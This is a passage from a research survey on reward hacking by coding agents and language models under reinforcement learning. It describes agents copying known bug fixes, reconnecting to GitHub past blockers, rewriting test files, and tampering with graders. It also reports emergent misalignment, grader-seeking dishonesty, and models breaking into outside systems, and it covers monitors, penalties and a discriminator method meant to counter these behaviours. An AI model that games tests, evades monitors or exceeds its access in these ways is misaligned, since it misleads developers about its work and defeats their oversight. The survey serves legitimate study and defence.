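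Fuzzing catches only the kinds of mistakes its designer thinks to generate. A fuzzer for the train puzzles would miss the list of labels unless someone had included lists in the test answers. Fuzzing also doesn't show which gaps the model is likely to use, and the multiplication experiment suggests that this matters more than the number of gaps.

Zhang's method fills part of that gap by using the model's own answers. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. This audit predicted fairly well which tasks would reward false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, against 2% on the others. The audit works best when training mostly repeats mistakes the model already makes. In the Olmo run on the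 train puzzles, the scores under the two sets of names did not diverge until about step 250, so the same audit at the start would probably have found very few lists.

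## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and when it stops, a test suite checks the result. Many training tasks come from code changes published on GitHub. To make a task, developers pick a change that fixed a reported bug, return the project to its state just before the change, and use the tests that came with the fix as the verifier.

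This gives developers a huge supply of checkable tasks, but each task already has a solution, usually a public one. An agent that finds the original fix and copies it will pass. Stricter tests can't catch this because the copied code is correct. Only a record of the agent's steps shows that it looked up the answer.

### Agents that looked up the fix

Alibaba's Qwen Team encountered this problem while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained several specialist models, including one for software engineering, and then combined their skills in a single model. The team trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning on GitHub bug fixes, rewarding it for completing the task.

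A software project normally includes a record of its past changes, and a carelessly made copy can also include later changes, including the fix. Before training, the team therefore removed the project's links to its online original and the labels that point to other versions. Later in training, the agents found new ways to get the same information. Some tried to reconnect their local copy to GitHub, and others tried to download the project's history again.

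The team let agents keep internet access, since they need it to install software and read documentation, but wrote a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access. An agent that tries such a command gets a message that the action is prohibited. After improving the rule, the team read records of the agents' work and found that the rule had effectively eliminated the copying.

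The report plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub bug fixes, for training with and without the blocker. The curve without the blocker is a poor measure of skill because it mixes repaired bugs with retrieved answers. With the blocker, the average number of turns an agent took rose from 50 to 130 during training. This increase is expected if agents have to work out the fix themselves, but it doesn't by itself show that the blocker caused it.

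*Maco-RL* (2026), from another group, reports similar copying in early training runs, where agents retrieved fixes from the project's history or copied the missing code from a duplicate elsewhere in the environment. The researchers removed the histories and duplicates, and restored the original test files before grading so that an agent's edits to them could not affect its score.

The Qwen Team later measured which shortcuts paid off. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it reviewed the steps of a smaller model's attempts at training tasks, in environments from which it had already removed the obvious leaks:

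| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the test machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team takes the low pass rates in the last three rows as a sign that its precautions had made those shortcuts less rewarding. But the comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and agents may take shortcuts mainly on hard ones. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time and attempts that tamper with the tests pass 40% of the time. The pass rate for tampering is below the overall average of 60%, but GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering.

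### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises that study and replicates its central findings with an open model.

The Anthropic researchers trained models by reinforcement learning in coding environments with known weaknesses, and hinted at those weaknesses in the models' instructions. Once the models had learned to exploit the tests, they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims in other settings. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour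 from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was *inoculation prompting*, which changes only the instructions. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but it doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model cheating with permission is following its instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience or deceit. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that the Anthropic researchers recommend it only as one defence among several.

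For their replication, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect so that a proper solution would fail, but left known ways to pass. They ran each condition four or five times and tested the models for misbehaviour unrelated to programming. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

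In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Its misalignment score, an average over ten measures, rose at about the same time as its cheating. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or when it trained in a version of the environment without the weaknesses, so reinforcement learning on code was not enough to cause the rise. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated on the tests but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

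Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses. The model expressed this view, even when challenged, and approved of its own exploits. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave after learning to hack.

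The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. In another replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. All of these experiments also make cheating much easier to learn than usual, because the model receives hints and, in the replication, cannot pass honestly. They are good evidence of what can follow from learning to cheat, but not of how often ordinary training teaches models to cheat.

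### Models that side with the grader

The habit of working out what the grader rewards could carry over to many tasks, unlike a trick for one kind of test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* looks for this habit by changing what a model believes about its grader. In that study, later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader.

The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of synthetic documents. In the first set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The second set reverses these preferences. If the first copy then uses more double quotes than the second, the model is following the grader, and if it uses fewer, the model is following the users. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority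 in most cases.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, covering three coding-style questions and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The growing shift towards the grader is an average over 14 coding evaluations. It was clear on two of the four main evaluations and smaller or uncertain on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

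A separate test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and others described the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
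|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that more training had improved the model.

Learning to exploit tests seems to strengthen this sensitivity. The researchers tested versions of two open models that an outside group had trained to do so. On one matter of style, the gpt-oss-120b version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

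### How often released models cheat

The models above were experimental or unfinished. Several organisations have measured cheating in released models, and their figures range from under 1% to more than 75%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string, under rules that limit what it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that identified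 the attempts may have missed some.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, from mathematical research to board games. In most environments, the agent had a difficult assignment and could find a clue leading to material it should not use, such as a colleague's submission. Using the clue to reach the material counted as cheating, but finding the clue did not. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

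On Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, part of a tracker published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% was the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported. Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
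| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

Both organisations found a wide gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the other two. Within CheatBench, however, a model's overall cheating rate was a poor predictor of its behaviour on bug fixes, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix. GPT-6 Sol cheated in 72% of cases overall but never on bug fixes, while Kimi K3 looked for the existing fix on 53% of those tasks. Developers have known about this leak since at least 2025, so some may have trained their models not to exploit it without making them more honest on other tasks.

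Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents would search for an existing fix when none was available. He gave nine models 20 tasks from three large software projects, with no internet access and no later changes in the project history. Nearly every model searched. Many first made an honest attempt, then looked for later versions of the project, and finally searched the rest of the computer for another copy. On the ten ffmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched this way on nine. Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so only on one, a build problem for which Gui considers the search ordinary engineering. He did not test OpenAI's models because his software was incompatible with them.

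### Why the rates differ so much

Models tend to cheat more on difficult tasks. In Gui's records, the searches typically began when an honest attempt stalled, and the two tasks with no searches were among those with the least variable results. Gui uses this variability to measure difficulty, which is imperfect because results also don't vary on a task that every attempt fails. Rogero cites a similar result from a benchmark by Thaman, where models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. The cheating rate measured on a benchmark of hard tasks will therefore be higher than the same models' rate on easier work.

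The wording of the task also affects how often agents cheat. CheatBench's assignments usually imply that the agent should work alone but don't list what it may not do. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" or a request that the agent submit its own work, cheating often fell substantially, but it did not disappear, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with the request. In a chess environment, cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence so that the task was to demonstrate chess ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess programs. Some of the original cheating may have come from agents that reasonably thought they could use any means to win.

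Earlier models were less responsive to such wording. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended.

The largest differences may come from how studies define cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) compares its way of counting cheating on cybersecurity tasks with that of an earlier audit. The audit looked only at successful attempts and found that 16 of 464, or 3.4%, had relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts, probing of the test system and searches clearly aimed at finding the solution. Gui's definition is broader still, and his most serious category includes listing the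 computer's installed libraries, which a programmer might do for honest reasons.

The reported cheating rate also depends on whether attempts or tasks are counted. For bug fixes, CheatBench marks a task as positive if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheats in 20% of its attempts and makes three independent attempts per task would cheat at least once on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the tasks.

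Measured rates of cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 vary widely with the test setup. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 of the model's attempts on a public set of bug fixes and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts, according to Rogero. Gui found almost no cheating by the same model and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. However, Cursor's agents could access the web and the project's history, while Gui's tasks came from a private collection and ran in a sealed environment. Gui's conclusion therefore seems too strong, because a model that doesn't try to cheat in a sealed environment may still copy an answer it can easily find.

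### What shows that RLVR is the cause

Gui calls the searches a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but his experiment doesn't test it. He observed finished models, as did AISI, Gray Swan, and Phan and colleagues, and outsiders cannot compare these with versions trained without RLVR. A model might also have learned to search a project's history from text about programming.

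Models can also learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning. Rogero mentions a model, trained on labelled X-rays, that recognised which hospital had taken an image and used that to predict pneumonia.

Comparisons within a training run are much better evidence. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model on bug fixes with and without penalties for shortcuts. Without the penalties, a growing share of the successful attempts relied on shortcuts. The number of tests passed could keep rising while the number of tasks solved without a shortcut fell sharply late in training. The o3 checkpoints, which come from successive stages of a single run, support the same conclusion. The researchers examined other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the synthetic documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

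These results and the train puzzle experiment show that rewarding a flawed check can make a model exploit it more, but they don't show that RLVR always has this effect. The attempt to find grader-seeking in Olmo 3 failed, and the models with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker come from companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on the details of a model's training, including its alignment training.

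### Whether more capable models cheat more

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship in its cybersecurity tests. In Rogero's survey of other work, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A benchmark of impossible tasks showed the same general pattern, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found less cheating among more capable models. Phan and colleagues report that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than later ones on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat.

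Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of the conflict. A stronger model solves more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, which leaves fewer tasks where cheating would raise its score. On tasks it can't solve, this advantage disappears, and its greater skill may help it find a shortcut. The same model can therefore cheat less than its predecessor on one benchmark and more on another.

Differences in training also seem to matter more than any general effect of capability. On CheatBench, the two Anthropic models scored 11% and 46%, and the two OpenAI models scored 47% and 72%. The low figures on Gray Swan's tracker belong to some of these companies' newest models, so progress does not inevitably lead to high rates.

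There is more agreement that the consequences of cheating grow as models become more capable. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on tests. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating matters because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. In its report, quoted by TechRadar, it says the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%".

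### Sealing the environment

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity to cheat. This worked for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and Gui notes that Cursor's scores fell substantially when the company blocked access to the web and the projects' histories. But his own results show that sealing the environment doesn't remove the tendency to search.

Patching one weakness may also just lead a policy that has learned to look for weaknesses to find another. Rogero recounts that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI withdrew that access and repaired the weaknesses but kept training the same models, which found another way to communicate through the system within days. Securing the environment before training avoids rewarding models for exploiting weaknesses, but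 it requires developers to foresee those weaknesses.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) tests a way to repair exploitable flaws in a training environment as they appear. A 32-billion-parameter model patches the environment while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains in it. The researchers compare this with penalties from a monitor that judges the policy's outputs. In 20 training runs, the penalties either favoured deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions, while repair preserved coding ability and the match between the policy's reasoning and its code. The policy edited each project in a single turn, so the method still needs testing on agents that work over many steps.

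### Better tests and penalties

Agents sometimes pass without doing the task because the tests don't match the instructions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes tests that checked something unrelated to the task and tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. The team built an AI judge that reads the instructions, explores the project and decides whether the tests measure what the instructions ask for. Training only on tasks that the judge accepted improved results on two of three sets of bug fixes and left the third about the same. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Better tests for those unsolved tasks would also remove a reason to cheat, though they can't stop an agent from copying a correct fix.

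For copying, the team used penalties. A monitor examines each attempt's commands, network access and edits for known patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. When it finds one, training lowers the reward for that part of the attempt. These are the average results over three sets of bug fixes:

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
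| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut rose by 20 percentage points, though some of that rise may be a change in method more than in ability, because a model that copied a fix might have been able to write one itself. The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

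The Qwen Team's penalties did better than those in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, perhaps because the Qwen Team's monitor checks the agent's actions, while the other monitor checks its output. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide a shortcut from that reasoning while still taking it.

The same kind of monitor both set the penalties and counted the shortcuts in the table, so a shortcut it didn't recognise would count as a legitimate pass. To limit this, *The Verification Horizon* has an AI reviewer inspect a sample of attempts after each stage of training and add any new shortcuts to the list. The reviewer can still add a shortcut only after agents have started using it and training has begun to reward it.

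## A discriminator trained on examples, tested on an editable test file

A monitor can penalise only the shortcuts that someone has specified. Demonstrations may help catch others, because an answer that games a test usually looks different from one that solves the problem. Damani and colleagues use this idea to train a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The policy receives the highest reward when an output passes the verifier and the discriminator classifies it as a demonstration.

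The method is called VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. In experiments, it kept bug fixes short and stories varied. The clearest test of reward hacking was an arithmetic task in which the model could edit its own test file.

### From artificial data to imitated behaviour

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the idea of training against a discriminator. A generator turns random noise into artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an example came from the real data. The two networks train in turn, the discriminator to tell real examples from artificial ones and the generator to make them harder to tell apart. The paper proves that in the ideal case this training has one solution, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the data exactly and the discriminator assigns every example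 a probability of one half.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the contest to behaviour. Their discriminator compares the situations a policy gets into, and its actions in them, with an expert's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this pushes the policy towards behaviour that is good by the expert's standards without anyone having to write those standards down as a reward. The method has a reputation for being hard to use. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of imitation methods under the same conditions and mainly recommended considering the non-adversarial ones.

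VARL keeps the discriminator but adds it to an ordinary verifier, so the demonstrations don't have to teach the policy what counts as correct.

### One training step

In the arithmetic task, the policy might receive the numbers 2, 29 and 54, the target 56, and two Python files. It has to write an expression such as (54/2) + 29 in `solution.py` and return the test file, `test.py`, unchanged.

At each step the policy writes eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts. The verifier runs each rollout's solution against the test file that the same rollout returned, which is the gap in this verifier. A *feature map*, written φ, then extracts the part of the output that the discriminator should compare with the demonstrations. Here it drops the written reasoning and keeps the two files. The discriminator D is a copy of the starting model with an added layer that outputs one number, the estimated probability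 that these files came from a demonstration. The reward is

reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × D(φ(output))

Suppose that in one group of eight, two rollouts solve the problem, two replace the test with one that always succeeds, and four give wrong answers. The discriminator's scores in this example are invented:

| Rollouts | Verifier | Discriminator | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
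| 2 honest solutions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.425 |
| 2 rewritten tests | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.075 |
| 4 wrong answers | 0 | not used | 0 | −0.175 |

With the verifier alone, all four passing rollouts would have an advantage of +0.5, and training would reinforce the hack as strongly as the solution. Adding the discriminator puts the hack's reward below the group average of 0.175, so training makes the hack less likely.

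The advantages in the table are differences from the mean, because Damani and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The omission matters when a group contains no honest solution. If a group has four hacks scored 0.1 and four failures scored 0, each hack gets an advantage of +0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise that to +1, and the discriminator's low score would have no effect.

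After scoring the rollouts, the algorithm updates the policy with one GRPO step. It also trains the discriminator to output 1 for demonstrations and 0 for policy outputs, using equal numbers of each.

### Keeping the discriminator useful

The policy can learn from the discriminator only while the discriminator's scores differ between outputs. A discriminator that recognises every policy output scores them all near zero, and one that has learned nothing scores them all at about 0.5. Damani and colleagues take several steps to keep the discriminator between these extremes.

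They train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested such a warm-up in GAD, a related method that trains a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Without the warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 on chat requests, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for plain fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers. *TAD* (2026), which applies the approach to robots, has no separate warm-up for the discriminator.

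VARL's discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the verifier. A failing output receives no reward regardless of its discriminator score, and training on failing outputs would let the discriminator succeed by detecting wrong answers instead of differences in how correct ones look.

If the discriminator is trained only on the latest outputs, the policy can drop a trick until the discriminator no longer recognises it, and then return to it. To prevent this, VARL keeps two stores of passing outputs, one with the most recent and one with a random sample of everything so far, and draws half of each training batch from each store. The best evidence for this precaution comes from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), whose method, RARO, also trains a language model against a learned critic. Without the store of past answers, RARO's policy cycled through patterns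 that temporarily misled the critic, and accuracy on mathematics problems was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% with the store.

VARL updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%, which stops it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

### What the policy is trained to maximise

If the discriminator is as good as possible, its output has a simple form. Let ρ be the share of demonstrations with some feature and π the share of the policy's outputs with it. The discriminator's training objective for that feature is

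ρ log D + π log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ/D = π/(1 − D), and so

D* = ρ / (ρ + π)

Suppose 10% of human outputs and 50% of the model's have a certain trait, such as an ominous tone or a rewritten test. An output with the trait scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and one without it scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, so training makes the trait rarer. If the model stops using the trait, outputs without it score only 0.47, and a single output with it would score 1. A fixed rule against the trait would drive it to zero, but the discriminator gives higher scores to whatever the model uses less often than humans do, so it can preserve variety as well as discourage excess.

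Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward for a prompt is a product of two terms:

expected reward = pass rate × Σ π(z) D(z)

The sum runs over the features z and measures how similar the policy's outputs are to the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues define π as the feature distribution over all the policy's outputs, but the product is correct in general only if π covers just the passing outputs. If a policy rewrites the test in half its outputs, and 20% of its honest attempts pass, rewritten tests make up 50% of all outputs but 83% of passing ones. The discriminator trains only on passing outputs, so it estimates the second share, which is the correct one for the formula.

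With the ideal discriminator, the similarity term becomes Σ ρπ/(ρ + π). Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the two distributions match, and in the example it is 0.405. A policy that matches the demonstrations and passes 60% of the time therefore gets the same reward as the mismatched policy would get by passing 74% of the time. Damani and colleagues describe multiplying correctness by similarity as putting correctness first, and a wrong answer does always get zero reward, but the policy can still give up some correctness to gain similarity.

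### Why the reward is a plain probability

Earlier adversarial methods usually trained the policy on a logarithm of the discriminator's output. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the cost in Ho and Ermon's method as log D, where D is the probability that an action came from the policy. The logarithm of a probability is negative, which causes a problem when a verifier gives wrong answers a reward of 0. In the example, a correct output with the trait would receive log 0.17, or about −1.8, and one without it about −0.4, so the policy would get the highest reward by answering incorrectly.

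The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), can be positive for a single output, but their average over passing outputs is minus the KL divergence from the demonstrations, so it is never above zero. Raising the pass rate would then lower the objective whenever the policy's style differed from the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues also consider two transformations that are always positive but, unlike the plain probability, which stays between 0 and 1, have no upper limit. One of them, √(D/(1 − D)), would turn a score of 0.99 into a reward of about 10, so a few outputs that happened to score high could dominate an update.

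### An arithmetic task with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed the arithmetic task in *Countdown-Code* to make hacking both possible and easy to measure. A model can cheat by rewriting `test.py`, or by changing the numbers or the target in `solution.py` to fit an expression it can find. The proxy reward comes from running the files the model returns. The true reward checks the expression against the original problem and is never used in training.

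The researchers first trained eight instruction-tuned models on the proxy reward alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at arithmetic, though all eight could have exploited the same loophole.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on solutions from a stronger model, a common step before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the proxy test. About 1.2% of those had cheated, because o4-mini sometimes edited the test without being asked when it could not find an answer. After this fine-tuning, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, so contaminated examples don't always have this effect.

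The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Higher shares led to earlier cheating, and in two of the three models the 5% share also led to less cheating. The researchers attribute these differences to the ratio of bad examples. But because the total was fixed at 2,000, a higher ratio also meant more bad examples (100, 200 or 400), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number.

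The behavior carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, the share of solutions that passed the visible tests by exploiting them rose from 3% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The model used a different exploit there, copying expected values from the visible tests into its code, which suggests that it had learned something more general than one edit to one file. A small language model identified these exploits, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

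Khalifa and colleagues also compared remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Effect on honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | An exact check, used once | Reached about 78%, the highest |
| Penalty for cheating during training | A detector for edited files | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to edit the tests | Nothing extra | Levelled off near 40% |
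| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Nothing extra | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Nothing extra | Fell early, then partly recovered |

All of them kept cheating below 20%. In this environment, cheating always changes a file in a way that a simple comparison can detect, so a developer who knows about the gap can close it easily. VARL is more interesting for gaps that nobody has noticed.

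### How VARL did on the task

Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions from o4-mini and then compared several kinds of further training. Because 10% of these solutions involved cheating, they were a worse set of demonstrations than Khalifa and colleagues' original.

With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained directly on the true reward, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. With ordinary RLVR from the same starting point, it cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. Neither fine-tuning alone nor training on the discriminator's score without the verifier improved accuracy much, though fine-tuning alone produced little cheating.

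Damani and colleagues compute the true reward by running the model's own `solution.py` against the original `test.py`. Unless that test takes its numbers and target from the original problem, a model that changed the target would count as correct. The same 3-billion-parameter model had found this trick in Khalifa and colleagues' runs. This leaves some doubt about the measurement, but it probably doesn't overturn the result, because after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions a model is more likely to edit the test, and the discriminator sees both files.

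Under VARL, the model began to cheat more around step 30, but the rate quickly fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that cheating had to become common before the discriminator could associate it with the model.

The formula for the ideal discriminator supports this explanation. When rewritten tests make up 2% of the model's passing answers and 10% of the demonstrations, they score 0.83 and honest solutions score 0.48, so training at first favors rewriting the tests. When they rise to half of the passing answers, they score 0.17 and honest solutions score 0.64. Cheating still gives a weak model a slightly higher average score, because rewritten tests always pass, while honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time average 0.13. Once honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, they average 0.39, well above the 0.17 for cheating.

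The same calculation predicts that at 60% accuracy, cheating should settle at about a fifth of the passing answers, and a policy that matched the demonstrations would cheat in a tenth of them. The measured rate of 1% was far lower than either. One possible reason is that o4-mini tended to cheat on problems it could not solve, so cheating on an easier problem would still look unlike a demonstration. Another is that the discriminator's training data still included cheating from around step 30, because past outputs were stored. Cheating may also have become so rare that it seldom appeared among the rollouts, like the lost colourings in the graph puzzles. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the rate may be different under other conditions.

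### Why the KL penalty did not help

A KL penalty also uses the demonstrations, since it keeps the policy close to a model fine-tuned on them. Damani and colleagues argue that it failed here because it works token by token. An answer with a rewritten test reuses most of the fine-tuned model's words and patterns, so each token looks ordinary on its own. The discriminator reads the finished files, where the rewritten test is obvious.

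The arithmetic suggests a somewhat different reason, which is that the KL penalty is small for cheating that the fine-tuned model already does some of the time. Adding up the expected token penalties over an answer gives exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers, so summing over tokens loses nothing. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats 10% of the time, as its demonstrations do. A policy that always cheats, in the same ways, has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. With the largest coefficient that Damani and colleagues tried, 0.01, the penalty is 0.023. Always passing is worth at least 0.4 more than solving 60% of the problems honestly, so the coefficient would have to be about 0.17 to cancel the advantage.

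Their experiment shows that weak penalties fail but does not test strong ones. A strong penalty would probably hold back accuracy too, as it did on the equation puzzles, because it penalizes any departure from the fine-tuned model, including better arithmetic. The discriminator penalizes only differences that show up in the features.

### Multiplying the two rewards or adding them

Many methods combine rewards by adding them. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for a model that accompanies a musician, with one reward for musical coherence, one for following rules and one from a discriminator. Damani and colleagues tried adding the verifier's and discriminator's rewards with equal weight on two of their tasks. This made little difference on bug fixing but gave substantially worse results on arithmetic.

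In the earlier example, honest-looking files score 0.6 and rewritten tests score 0.1. If this score is added to the reward for passing, a rewritten test gets 1.1, because it still collects the full reward for passing. An honest attempt gets, on average, 0.6 plus its chance of success, so cheating gets a higher reward until the model can solve more than half of the problems. If the two are multiplied, cheating gets 0.1 and an honest attempt gets, on average, 0.6 times its chance of success, so honesty gets a higher reward from a success rate of about 17% upwards. The fine-tuned model started at about 20%, which is high enough for multiplication to favour honest attempts but too low for addition to do so.

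If the two rewards are added, a larger weight on the discriminator would also deter cheating, but it would reward wrong answers for looking right. The rewards conflict less in bug fixing, since a small edit can be both correct and typical of the edits people make. This may be why the choice mattered less there.

### Doing without a verifier

Methods related to VARL mostly address tasks that have no verifier, so the comparison with demonstrations has to teach correctness too. In RARO, one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic reads that answer next to an expert's, reasons in writing, and either picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and each gets a little over half for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would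 have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy's reward would be random in those cases.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with fine-tuning on the same expert answers and with RLVR, which had access to a verifier:

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
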